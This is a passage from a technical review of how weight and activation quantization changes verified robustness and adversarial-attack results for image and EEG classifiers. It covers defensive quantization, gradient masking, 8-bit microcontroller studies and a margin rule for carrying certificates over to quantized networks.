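In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared twelve digit classifiers, covering three architectures at 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits each. They trained eleven with quantization-aware training and took the smallest 6-bit one from an earlier study. All twelve had an accuracy between 96.8% and 97.6%, but within each architecture, networks with more bits were robust on more images at the same ε. For the smallest architecture, they also computed the largest radius at which the network remains robust for each image. The average was 5 grey levels at 4 bits and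 9 at 6 bits, although the accuracy of these two networks differed by only 0.3 points.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The verifier computed the largest radius for only 59 of 100 images at 4 bits and 68 at 6 bits, so the two averages cover different sets of images. The shares of robust images also count only solved cases. For the architecture with two hidden layers at a radius of 6, the verifier solved only two of 50 cases at 6 bits but all of them at 8 and 10 bits. Each bit-width also had its own training run, and the study reports only one network per combination, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

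Robustness rose overall with more bits in both studies, although Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with the earlier one, saying that more bits improve robustness under quantization-aware training but not under post-training quantization. In the earlier study, the post-training digit classifier went from being robust on 69.7% of images at 6 bits to 91.4% at 9. Its verdicts on individual images did not improve steadily, but Zhang and colleagues did not follow individual images from one bit width to the next. Their networks also do not share a full-precision original, so they could not count guarantees lost to quantization.

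The same number of bits also gives different precision in the two studies. Zhang and colleagues place all but one of a weight's bits after the binary point, so their 4-bit weights have a step of 1/8, which is finer than the 1/4 step in the 6-bit network of Giacobbe and colleagues. Together with the training method, the finer step helps to explain why the 4-bit network reaches 96.8% accuracy while the 6-bit network reaches only 73.4%.

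### From 6 bits to 32

*Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* covers the widest range of bit-widths and is the source of the iris verdicts that flipped back and forth. The iris network has 27 properties, for nine box sizes around a typical flower of each species. The vowel network, which takes five-by-five-pixel images, has 25, for five box sizes around each letter. The number of properties that hold at the three most common widths is as follows.

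| Network | Properties | Hold at 8 bits | Hold at 16 bits | Hold at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 27 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Vowels | 25 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

There is no full-precision baseline, but the 32-bit version is a reasonable substitute. Six of the 52 verdicts at 8 bits differ from those at 32 bits, but only one at 16 bits does. The 8-bit iris network lost two guarantees, and none of the properties that failed at 32 bits held at 8 bits. The 8-bit vowel network lost no guarantees, and four properties that failed at 32 bits held at 8 bits.

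Verdicts mostly stop changing at about 12 bits for the iris network and 14 for the vowel network, apart from some timeouts and one iris property that changes again at 32 bits. The paper concludes that safety is mostly stable across quantization levels, and that this supports aggressive quantization if accompanied by some verification. Safety is mostly stable in the wider formats, but devices commonly use 8 bits, which is below the level where either network's verdicts settle. The digit classifier's verdicts settled at about 9 bits, but its perturbations were much smaller, so a direct comparison is difficult.

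The counterexamples also change with precision. At 8 bits, the vowel images have fewer possible grey levels, and the altered pixels are easy to see. At 32 bits, the verifier returned images with faint noise across the whole picture, which a person might not notice.

Most verdict changes were from holding to failing in the iris network and from failing to holding in the vowel network. This may be because of how many properties held before quantization. At 32 bits, 25 of the 27 iris properties hold, so only two could change from failing to holding. Of the 25 vowel properties, 19 fail, so only six could change from holding to failing. The digit classifier fits the same pattern. It started with 223 robust images and 21 attackable ones, and far more images lost robustness than gained it.

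This could also explain a result in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, which compared four digit classifiers with versions produced by PyTorch's standard 8-bit quantization. The full-precision networks resisted attack better for small ε, but the quantized ones did better beyond a certain ε. As ε grows, fewer images are robust and more are attackable, so rounding has fewer chances to make a robust image attackable and more chances to do the reverse. However, the study counts an image as resisting attack whenever the verifier found no counterexample, even if it timed out. At the largest radius tested, the verifier left 34% of images undecided for one of the quantized networks and none for another. Some of the quantized networks' apparent advantage may therefore come from counting undecided images as resisting attack.

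More recent studies have not repeated the exact count, but two from 2026 give related figures. *ProCerDCL* (2026) applied simulated 8-bit post-training quantization with a separate scale for each channel, which changed the predicted class of 2 out of 400 unaltered inputs. Any guarantee for the original class fails on those two inputs even without an attack. For the other inputs, the study tests robustness statistically instead of proving it exactly, so its results do not show how many guarantees failed elsewhere in the ball.

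Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026) studied a different guarantee in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*. These networks compute an output by repeating a calculation until it converges, and the guarantee is a proof that it always will. On MNIST, the networks still converged after post-training quantization to 5 or more bits, but not to 3 or 4. Quantization-aware training restored convergence at 4 bits. The change is sharp because the guarantee depends on a single margin for the whole network, computed from the weights. A classifier has a separate robustness margin for every image, so its guarantees fail at different bit-widths.

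## What is defensive quantization, and do quantized networks resist attacks better or worse?

Exact verification does not yet scale to most image classifiers in use, so researchers usually test those by attacking them. They alter each test image within the allowed ε and report the accuracy under attack, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This is an upper limit on the share of images for which the network is both correct and robust, since a better attack may find counterexamples the first one missed.

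Such tests have given contradictory results for quantized networks. Some researchers found that rounding makes a network easier to attack, while others found that it protects the network. Much of the apparent protection disappears under stronger attacks, and at 8 bits the best tests show hardly any difference from full precision. Defensive quantization, a training method from 2019, is based on the view that ordinary rounding makes networks more vulnerable, and it aims to make rounding protect them instead.

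### How rounding enlarges a disturbance

Rounding looks as if it should help the defender. On a grid with steps of 0.25, the values 0.30 and 0.36 both round to 0.25, so a disturbance of 0.06 disappears. But 0.36 and 0.39 round to 0.25 and 0.5, so a disturbance of only 0.03 becomes one of 0.25. Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step s, written r, guarantees no more than

|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ |a − b| + s.

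Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured which effect prevails. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the network's error. For 128 images, they measured the Euclidean distance between the first layer's outputs with and without the attack, divided by the length of the clean output, both before and after rounding the outputs to 3 bits. Rounding reduced this relative distance when ε was small and increased it when ε exceeded about 3 grey levels.

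The reduction for small ε depends on where the values lie. If they were spread evenly between grid points, a disturbance d smaller than the grid spacing s would cross a rounding threshold with probability d/s and would then become a change of s. The average change would stay at d, but the average squared change would rise from d² to s·d, so the Euclidean distance would grow. The reduction therefore implies that many values lie well away from a threshold. That is plausible after a ReLU, which leaves many values at or near zero. Lin and colleagues used a version that also caps its output at 6, so with 3 bits everything below about 0.4 rounds to zero.

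A change of a few grey levels is small compared with an image's full range of 255, but it grows as it passes through the network. In VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 layers of weights, the relative distance increased from layer to layer, and faster with fewer bits. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification, a term they take from earlier work on attacks. By the deeper layers, the disturbance is large enough for rounding to enlarge it further rather than erase it. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) extends the argument to rounded weights, which add an error at each layer that later layers can amplify even when the input is unaltered.

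Amplification would explain the accuracies Lin and colleagues measured. At 5 bits, VGG-16 and a 28-layer Wide ResNet classified clean images about as well as at full precision. But under FGSM with ε at 8 grey levels, the 5-bit VGG-16 was 25.3 points less accurate than its full-precision version, and the 5-bit Wide ResNet was 9.2 points below its own.

### A penalty on amplification

Defensive quantization tries to stop the growth. A function has Lipschitz constant k if the distance between two outputs is never more than k times the distance between the two inputs. For a network made of layers φ₁ to φ_L, the constants multiply:

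Lip(f) ≤ Lip(φ₁) × Lip(φ₂) × … × Lip(φ_L).

Sixteen layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1.5 each could enlarge a disturbance by a factor of up to 657. If every constant is at most 1, the disturbance cannot grow, so it is still small compared with the rounding step when it reaches the deepest layer.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance is the largest singular value of W, meaning the largest factor by which W can stretch an input. Computing singular values at every training step would take too long. Lin and colleagues instead add a penalty to the usual training loss:

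loss = classification loss + (β/2) × Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all layers, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from a constant that depends on the shape of W, each layer's term equals the sum of (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ of W. The penalty is therefore smallest when every singular value is 1, so that the layer neither stretches nor shrinks its input in the directions it responds to. The idea comes from earlier work on full-precision networks by Cisse and colleagues. In a residual network, which adds the outputs of parallel branches, the addition could itself enlarge a disturbance, so Lin and colleagues replace it with a weighted average.

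Training applies this penalty while simulating the rounding. The method rounds the intermediate values, and its bit-widths refer only to those. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) point out in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* that the method assumes floating-point weights. It therefore does not produce a network for an integer-only chip.

### How much does quantization itself contribute?

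The main experiment used the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and FGSM with an ε of 8 grey levels. These are the accuracies under attack, in per cent.

| Penalty strength β | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits | 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 39.3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 19.0 | 30.2 |
| 0.0003 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 41.1 | 40.1 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| 0.0006 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
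| 0.001 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 50.4 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 51.8 |

Without the penalty, every quantized network did worse than the full-precision one. At the two weaker penalty settings, most still did worse than the full-precision network with the same penalty, but at the strongest setting in the table, all of them did better. The strongest penalty alone raised the full-precision network from 39.3% to 49.1%, and quantization added at most another 2.7 points, or 1.8 on average over the five bit-widths. Most of the gain over an ordinary full-precision network therefore comes from the penalty. The table doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so it's unclear whether the remaining 2 or 3 points exceed that variation.

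The penalty helps quantized networks more than full-precision ones, because it repairs the damage from rounding. At 5 bits, accuracy under attack rose by 21.6 points. At 1 bit it rose from 9.0% to 51.3%, partly because accuracy on clean images also rose, from 42.0% to 95.8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the better clean accuracy to the narrower range of intermediate values, which saturate less often. In a separate test with 4-bit values on a residual network, lowering the cap from 6 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 0.9 points under ordinary training but did not reduce it with the penalty. At 4 bits, accuracy under attack peaked at a β of 0.002 and slowly declined as the penalty grew stronger.

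FGSM takes a single step, so it is a weak attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and returns to the ε-ball whenever a step leaves it. Lin and colleagues also tested transferred attacks, using altered images they built on a separately trained VGG-16. For these tests they used 1-bit intermediate values and a β of 0.002. Some networks also had adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, again with ε at 8 grey levels.

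| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.8 | 39 | 1 | 64 |
| defensive quantization | 95.9 | 53 | 4 | 50 |
| adversarial training | 91.6 | 52 | 43 | 91 |
| adversarial training and defensive quantization | 94.0 | 63 | 50 | 92 |

On its own, defensive quantization raised accuracy under PGD from 1% to 4%, so almost all its resistance to FGSM was due to the weakness of that attack. Against transferred PGD examples, it lowered accuracy by 14 points, which contradicts Lin and colleagues' claim that their method consistently improves resistance to transferred attacks. On a second dataset, photographs of house numbers, the same comparison showed a small gain, from 58% to 60%.

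The method looks more useful when combined with adversarial training, where it added 7 points under PGD and 2.4 points on clean images. But the comparison has no full-precision network with both adversarial training and the penalty, so we can't tell whether the 1-bit rounding helped. Judging by the first table, most of the gain probably came from the penalty.

The 9-point loss that motivated the method was measured with FGSM, which tests how easily a single gradient step fools the network. An ordinary full-precision Wide ResNet has hardly any robustness at this ε even before quantization. It keeps only 1% accuracy under PGD, so quantization can lower its accuracy under that attack by at most one more point.

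### Why the penalty does not certify anything

These accuracies measure resistance to the attacks that Lin and colleagues tried. They are not certificates, because the method, unlike training methods that yield certificates, does not compute a bound on the scores over the ball.

The penalty also doesn't strictly bound the Lipschitz constant. It is only one term in the training loss, so singular values can end up above 1 if that reduces the classification loss enough. Alizadeh, Behboodi and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness*, add two objections. For a convolutional layer, the method reshapes the stored weights into a matrix, and the singular values of that matrix can differ greatly from the factor by which the convolution stretches its input. The penalty also ignores some operations, such as the activation functions. Ignoring a ReLU is harmless because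 its Lipschitz constant is 1. But each block in the networks of Lin and colleagues also normalizes its channels, which multiplies each channel by a factor that can exceed 1, and the penalty doesn't cover this step.

Even with exact control of the weights, the product formula bounds only the network without rounding. Rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close while their outputs differ by a whole step. With rounding, each layer can add as much as one step to the difference in each value, as in the inequality for r above.

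The attacks and the penalty also use different measures of distance. The attacks may change every pixel by ε, whereas the penalty concerns Euclidean distance. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. The scores of a network with a constant of 1 could still change by as much as 1.74, which is harmless only if the correct class leads by a wide enough margin.

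Alizadeh and colleagues use "robustness" to mean that a network keeps its ordinary accuracy after rounding, which is a different aim from resisting an attacker who controls the input. They treat the rounding error as a disturbance of at most half a step in every weight and intermediate value. To a first approximation, this error can raise the loss by at most half a step times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so they train the network to keep that sum small. The same set of weights can then be used at several bit-widths.

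### How rounding hides gradients

Most attacks follow a gradient, and rounding the intermediate values removes it. *Breaking TinyML* (Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues, 2026) compares the rounding to a staircase. The slope is zero on each flat section and undefined at each jump. Without a useful slope, the attack fails, and the network looks robust even though its counterexamples still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

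An attacker who has the weights can get around the rounding as quantization-aware training does, by ignoring it when computing the gradient. Attackers who can only query the network have to estimate the slope from its outputs. The ZOO attack, for example, raises and then lowers one pixel's value by a tiny amount h and divides the difference between the two outputs by 2h. If both inputs lead to the same rounded values, the estimate is zero. If they fall on either side of a jump, the estimate is very large. With h at 0.0001 and a jump of 1/16 in the output, it is 312.5, which is almost useless for predicting the effect of a larger change.

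In *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019) ran five attacks on networks they trained with 1 to 4 bits. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attack | Full precision | 1-bit weights only | Weights and intermediate values, 1 bit | Weights and intermediate values, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
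| none | 89 | 88 | 79 | 88 |
| FGSM | 12 | 11 | 66 | 18 |
| iterated FGSM | 7 | 7 | 66 | 6 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 3 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| SPSA | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| ZOO | 0 | 0 | 56 | 73 |

SPSA brought the 4-bit network down to 0%, even though the network had seemed very well defended against ZOO. Both attacks use only the network's outputs, but SPSA uses a gradient estimate suited to noisy functions. Rounding only the weights made almost no difference to any attack, as expected if the flat steps in the intermediate values hinder the attacks.

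The 1-bit network in the fourth column seems to keep some resistance even against the best attacks. The Carlini and Wagner attack also had to change the inputs more, by an average Euclidean distance of 0.78 compared with 0.58 at full precision. Bernhard and colleagues suspect that the loss of such a network is simply hard to optimize over.

Gupta and Ajanthan confirmed this suspicion for other 1-bit networks and found a cause unrelated to flat steps. Attacks usually follow the gradient of the training loss, which contains the factor p − y, where p holds the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Weights of −1 and 1 can produce such large scores that the correct class gets a probability of almost exactly 1, which makes the factor and the gradient effectively zero. Multiplying all the scores by the same small positive number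 restores the gradient by making the probabilities less extreme. It doesn't change their order, so the network's answers stay the same.

With ε at 8 grey levels, ordinary PGD left a ResNet-18 with 1-bit weights at 27.0% accuracy and a VGG-16 whose weights and intermediate values were both 1-bit at 78.0%. With twenty random starting points per image, PGD still left them at 17.9% and 59.3%. After the rescaling, PGD with just one starting point brought the ResNet-18 to 0% and the VGG-16 to 0.01%.

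This result seems to conflict with Bernhard and colleagues, who found no hidden gradients in networks where only the weights were 1-bit. An important difference is that Gupta and Ajanthan made every layer binary, whereas Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers at full precision. Gupta and Ajanthan also tested binary networks on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Those networks had floating-point first and last layers and learned scaling factors in the other layers, and ordinary PGD succeeded on them every time.

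Hidden gradients can often be detected by comparing two attacks. A direct attack on a network should do more damage than examples transferred from another network, so if the transferred examples do more, the network is probably hiding its gradients from the direct attack. Lin and colleagues used this check on an earlier defence that passes intermediate values through a tanh curve before rounding them to 2 bits. After adversarial training, the network's accuracy was 71.0% under direct attack but only 61.6% under transferred attack, where the full-precision network reached 65.6%. When they replaced the tanh with their capped ReLU, the figures were 48.9% and 59.4%, so the network no longer showed this sign of hidden gradients, but it also lost its advantage. Gupta and Ajanthan also found that more steps did not make PGD stronger on their binary networks, although they normally do. In the digit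 experiment of Giacobbe and colleagues, too, a gradient attack missed counterexamples only at the lower bit-widths.

### Eight-bit networks on microcontrollers

In *David and Goliath*, Costa and Pinto (2024) tested networks small enough to fit on a microcontroller, quantized after training with Google's runtime for such chips. They attacked the 8-bit networks directly, using methods that need only a network's outputs. They also built adversarial examples on the full-precision network, rounded them and fed them to the 8-bit one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy without attack was 88.3% at full precision and 87.5% at 8 bits. They found the following accuracies under attack.

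| Attack | Full precision | 8 bits, direct | 8 bits, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7 | 87.5 | 39.6 |
| Square (maximum norm) | 6.1 | 82.3 | 29.9 |
| Boundary | 7.7 | 6.5 | 69.7 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 | 13.0 | 66.2 |
| AutoAttack | 7.1 | – | 9.8 |

ZOO never fooled the 8-bit network. The Square attack, which tries random square patches and keeps those that raise the error, appeared harmless when it queried the 8-bit network but did serious damage when it queried the full-precision one instead. Estimated gradients were 88% zeros at 8 bits, compared with 70% at full precision. AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, lost almost none of its effectiveness when transferred.

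Costa and Pinto nevertheless conclude that 8-bit networks are generally more robust, because the average distance from an image to the nearest class boundary increases as precision falls. Their evidence is the Boundary attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and moves towards the original for as long as the class stays wrong. It ended at an average Euclidean distance of 0.19 from the original on the full-precision network and 1.38 on the 8-bit one. Their AutoAttack results are evidence against this conclusion. The AutoAttack examples lie at an average distance of 0.17 and fool the 8-bit network on most images, so most images must have an 8-bit counterexample far closer than 1.38. The Boundary attack's larger distance on the 8-bit network therefore shows how much harder it was for the attack to find close counterexamples there.

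Their other evidence is DeepFool, an attack that changes an image just enough to cross the nearest decision boundary. On its examples, accuracy was 6.6% for the full-precision network, 46.1% for the 16-bit one and 78.4% for the 8-bit one. About half the examples stopped working at 16 bits, as one would expect if rounding shifted the boundary slightly, inwards about as often as outwards. At 8 bits, the rounding of the image probably matters more. DeepFool changed each pixel value by about 0.001 on average. If those values run from 0 to 1, that is a quarter of a grey level, and rounding to 8 bits erases most of it before the first layer. Examples that barely cross the boundary are the first to fail, as they are when ordinary image files round pixels to whole numbers.

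An attacker may not have the full-precision network, so Huckelberry and colleagues tested a transferred attack that builds a substitute for it. They sent 50,000 images to the 8-bit network, recorded only the class it returned for each, and trained a full-precision copy on those classes. The copies agreed with the original on about 83% of CIFAR-10 images. PGD examples built on a copy, with ε at 8/255, reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, and the same procedure reduced the full-precision network's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%. When the task was to detect whether a person is in the picture, PGD reduced accuracy from 86.1% to 75.7% for the 8-bit network and from 86.5% to 74.4% for the full-precision one.

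Huckelberry and colleagues' attack works about equally well on quantized and unquantized networks, so their figures do not support their claim that it exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. It stands out at 8 bits only because ZOO and Square, whose results they took from Costa and Pinto, do badly there. The comparison with Square in the maximum norm is also uneven, since their attack could change each pixel about three times as much.

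### Brain-signal decoders at 8 bits

The cleanest comparison at 8 bits uses a different kind of data, electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG). In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) studied decoders that use these recordings to tell which of four movements a person is imagining. For each of nine people, they trained a small convolutional network called EEGNet with three random seeds and compared it with 8-bit versions from post-training quantization and quantization-aware training. They attacked all versions using PGD with 20 steps, five random starts and the same ε. Here ε is 0.005, with no natural unit because the preprocessed signals have none.

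| EEGNet version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| full precision | 57.4 | 22.8 |
| 8 bits, post-training quantization | 57.4 | 22.6 |
| 8 bits, quantization-aware training | 57.5 | 22.5 |

A second architecture behaved the same way, with 42.4% accuracy under PGD at full precision and 42.1% at 8 bits. Rehman and Shafique then checked for hidden gradients. Examples built on the full-precision EEGNet reduced the accuracy of the post-training quantized version to 22.8%, almost exactly as far as the direct attack did. The cosine between the two networks' gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.998.

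The attacks ran on a simulation of 8-bit arithmetic, so Rehman and Shafique repeated part of the test on an NVIDIA Jetson board. The board gave the same class as the simulation for about 95% to 98% of inputs, clean or attacked, and accuracy under PGD differed by at most about half a percentage point. Some layers on the board ran in 32-bit arithmetic because the software could not run them in 8 bits. The study covers one dataset and two small networks, and all its attacks are gradient-based. It is good evidence that 8-bit rounding does not protect these decoders, but weaker evidence about lower bit-widths or other kinds of network.

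### Why published answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of ε. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) varied both ε and the training method for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With ε at 8/255, networks without adversarial training kept between 0% and 0.02% accuracy at every bit-width, so quantization made almost no difference. With ε at 1/255, rounding the intermediate values to 2 bits raised accuracy under PGD by 33.5 points, and rounding the weights to 2 bits raised it by 7.3. These gains fit Lin and colleagues' finding that rounding erases small disturbances, but they could also come from hidden gradients, which are most likely at such low bit-widths.

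Training matters even more. Li and colleagues quantized an adversarially trained network in three ways. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD with ε = 8/255.

| Method | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | Full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| post-training quantization | 76.2 / 47.8 | 77.0 / 47.7 | 77.0 / 46.6 | 77.1 / 46.4 |
| quantization-aware training on clean images | 89.0 / 0.1 | 90.3 / 0.1 | 90.5 / 0.0 | 90.9 / 0.0 |
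| quantization-aware training on attacked images | 76.2 / 48.5 | 77.6 / 47.6 | 77.4 / 47.4 | 77.5 / 46.3 |

Post-training quantization preserved the network's learned resistance. In Li and colleagues' table, resistance rises slightly, by 1.4 points, from full precision to 4 bits, although their text says it declines with fewer bits. Quantization-aware training on clean images destroyed the resistance. The training caused this loss, not the rounding, because the same training at full precision had the same effect. An engineer who fine-tunes a robust network for low-bit hardware on ordinary images may therefore get an accurate network with no resistance. Training on attacked images avoids this, but Li and colleagues estimate that it takes seven times as much extra computation as ordinary training.

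Adversarially trained networks seem to resist attacks less well at 1 bit. Gupta and Ajanthan trained four ResNet-18 networks on attacked images, one at full precision and three with 1-bit weights. Under the most successful attack on each, the full-precision network kept 47.2% accuracy and the binary ones kept between 39.3% and 42.1%. The gap remains under attacks designed to overcome hidden gradients.

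Studies also disagree about whether attacks transfer between networks, and how the networks are related matters. Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each bit-width, and the gradients of any two were nearly perpendicular. In the EEG study, the 8-bit networks were made directly from the full-precision one, and their gradients were almost the same. Costa and Pinto also quantized a finished network, yet they report a cosine of 0 between the full-precision and 16-bit gradients on CIFAR-10, where PGD examples built at full precision worked equally well on the 16-bit version. That would be surprising if the gradients were perpendicular, so the cosine may be an artefact of how they computed the gradients, which involved converting the quantized networks back to floating point.

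Even if a quantized network exactly matched the original's accuracy under attack, that would not show that the original's certificates still hold, because some inputs can gain robustness while others lose it, leaving the overall share unchanged, as happened in the digit experiment.

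## When is the margin large enough to absorb the quantization error?

A certificate for the full-precision network f also holds for its quantized version f̂ if the correct class leads by more than quantization can reduce that lead. Let the margin m be the smallest lead of the correct class's score over any other score in f, anywhere in the ε-ball around x. Let δ be an upper bound on how much quantization changes any score at any input in the ball. Quantization can then reduce the lead by at most 2δ, so f̂ is robust at x if m > 2δ.

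### The margin rule

Let c be the correct class, j any other class and x′ any input in the ball. Quantization can lower the score of c by at most δ and raise the score of j by at most δ, so

f̂_c(x′) − f̂_j(x′) ≥ (f_c(x′) − δ) − (f_j(x′) + δ) ≥ m − 2δ > 0.

Class c therefore has the highest score at every input in the ball, including x itself.

The factor of 2 covers the case where rounding moves the two scores in opposite directions. They often move together, and if rounding raises both by the same amount, the lead doesn't change. A sharper rule directly bounds how much rounding can shrink the lead. For instance, the chain of three neurons compares one score with an exact threshold, so its margin only has to exceed the largest downward error in that score.

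The proof doesn't depend on how f̂ came from f, so the rule also works for other kinds of compression, and it can transfer results from either network to the other. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, apply it to pruning, which removes weights from a network. They verify the pruned network, because it is smaller, and transfer the result to the original. If no score differs by more than τ between the two networks anywhere in the ball, their margins differ by at most 2τ. The original is therefore robust if the pruned network's margin exceeds 2τ, and it can be attacked if that margin is −2τ or lower (they count a tie as an attack). With quantization, an attack transfers only if its input also lies on the grid of f̂.

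A verifier that reports only "robust" shows that the margin m is positive, but not how large it is. Certifying a larger ball doesn't show this either, because the correct class's score can be only slightly higher than the others throughout a large region. Methods that enclose the network's outputs can report a lower bound on m. With any other tool, the user can subtract 2δ from the bias of the correct class's score and verify again. If the altered network is robust, the original network's margin is greater than 2δ.

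### When the device rounds its inputs

The rule compares f and f̂ at the same input. If a device rounds each incoming value to the nearest grid point, each value can shift by up to half an input step, so f̂ may process a point near x′ that lies outside the ball.

One remedy is to prove the margin over a slightly larger ball, with radius ε plus half an input step. In the earlier example, ε was 0.48 and the Q3 device rounded 0.48 to 1/2. Half a Q3 step is 0.0625, so a margin proved up to 0.5425 would cover that point. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* avoids the excess above 1/2 by rounding the ends of each input's range. The range from 0 to 0.48 becomes 0 to 1/2, and no input in the original range can round to a value outside the new one, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers.

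The other remedy keeps the ball unchanged and counts input rounding as part of the quantization error, so δ has to bound the difference between f at x′ and f̂ at the rounded x′ for every real x′ in the ball. Neither remedy is necessary if the inputs are already on the grid, as 8-bit pixels are on a device with a matching input format.

### Bounding the error layer by layer

A simple bound on δ follows from the arithmetic of one neuron, as long as nothing saturates. The full-precision neuron multiplies the values a from the previous layer by its weights w. The quantized neuron multiplies slightly different values â by slightly different weights ŵ. The two sums differ by

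ŵ·â − w·a = ŵ·(â − a) + (ŵ − w)·a.

The first term is the error from earlier layers, multiplied by the weights. The second is the error in the weights, multiplied by the values they act on. The bias error and the rounding of the result come on top. If E bounds the error in every value that enters a layer, the error in every value that leaves it is at most

E′ = N·E + ω·A + β + ρ.

Here N is the largest sum of absolute quantized weights into any one neuron, ω is the largest weight error, and A is the largest possible sum, within the ball, of the absolute values entering the layer. β is the largest bias error, and ρ is the largest error from rounding the result. With a step of s and rounding to nearest, ω, β and ρ are each at most s/2, but with truncation ρ can approach s. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so it doesn't increase the error. The calculation starts with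 E = 0 if the inputs are on the grid, and E′ for the last layer is δ.

Each layer's new error passes through all later layers, so the factors N multiply. Li and colleagues prove a general version for any two networks with the same number of layers, provided that each layer of one network has a finite Lipschitz constant. For quantization, this has to be the full-precision network, because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant.

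### A two-layer network in Q4 and Q5

Consider a classifier with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two scores:

h₁ = ReLU(0.9x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.1)

h₂ = ReLU(−0.4x₁ + 0.7x₂ + 0.2)

y₁ = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂

y₂ = −0.3h₁ + 0.9h₂

Suppose the input is (3/4, 1/4), the correct class is 1, and ε = 1/8. Class 1 leads by 1.1h₁ − 1.5h₂. This lead is smallest at (5/8, 3/8), where x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest. There h₁ is 0.55 and h₂ is 0.2125, so the margin is 0.286.

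Suppose the inputs are already on the grid and the device compares the final sums without rounding them. The two inputs add up to at most 1.25 within the ball, so the error in a hidden value is at most s/2 × (1.25 + 1 + 1), or 1.625s. The hidden values add up to at most 1.0625, so δ = N × 1.625s + 1.0625 × s/2.

| | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|
| step s | 0.0625 | 0.03125 |
| bound on the error in a hidden value | 0.102 | 0.051 |
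| N for the output layer | 1.438 | 1.406 |
| δ | 0.179 | 0.088 |
| 2δ | 0.358 | 0.176 |

In Q5, 2δ is below the margin of 0.286, so the quantized network is robust. In Q4, 2δ is above the margin, so the rule does not show whether the network is robust.

The Q4 network is also robust. It has only 25 allowed inputs, and the smallest lead across all of them is 0.352, larger than the full-precision network's. The largest error in either score is 0.039, less than a quarter of the bound. The bound is loose because it assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and acts in the harmful direction. With δ = 0.039, the margin rule would have easily certified the Q4 network, so a tighter way of computing δ is worth some effort.

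### Why a positive margin survives every sufficiently fine format

Every term in the recursion except N is proportional to the step size. N depends on how the weights round, so it can rise or fall as bits are added. Replacing N with the corresponding sum for the full-precision weights, plus half a step per weight, gives a slightly larger bound that always falls as bits are added. Each extra bit after the binary point then cuts δ at least in half. So for any positive margin m, some format satisfies 2δ < m, and the quantized network is robust in that format and in every finer one. Finer grids add new inputs, but the margin covers every real-valued input in the ball. In the example, Q5 is already fine enough.

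This assumes that the extra bits increase the total bit-width. If the total is fixed, each added fractional bit halves the range, and values may saturate.

If the full-precision network has a counterexample, the quantized network has one too when the format is fine enough. Suppose a rival class strictly leads at some point in the ball. Because f is continuous, that class leads throughout a small region of the ball. A fine enough grid has points in that region, and a small enough δ leaves the rival ahead at them. So in fine enough formats, the verdict matches that of the full-precision network, unless the margin is exactly zero.

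Verdicts can still change back and forth in coarse formats. When the chain's threshold is 5/16, its margin is 1/16, and the downward error is always smaller than one step. From Q4 upwards, a step is at most 1/16, so the chain is robust in all of those formats. In Q1, Q2 and Q3, the error could exceed the margin, but it does so only in Q2. By the same reasoning, the iris property whose verdict changed at 32 bits, in a format with 26 fractional bits, probably has a very small margin.

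### Tracking the difference with QEBVerif

Computing δ by bounding each network's outputs separately and subtracting the bounds can greatly overestimate the error, because it ignores that both networks receive the same input. If both networks produce scores between 0 and 10, this method gives a δ of 10, even if the networks are identical.

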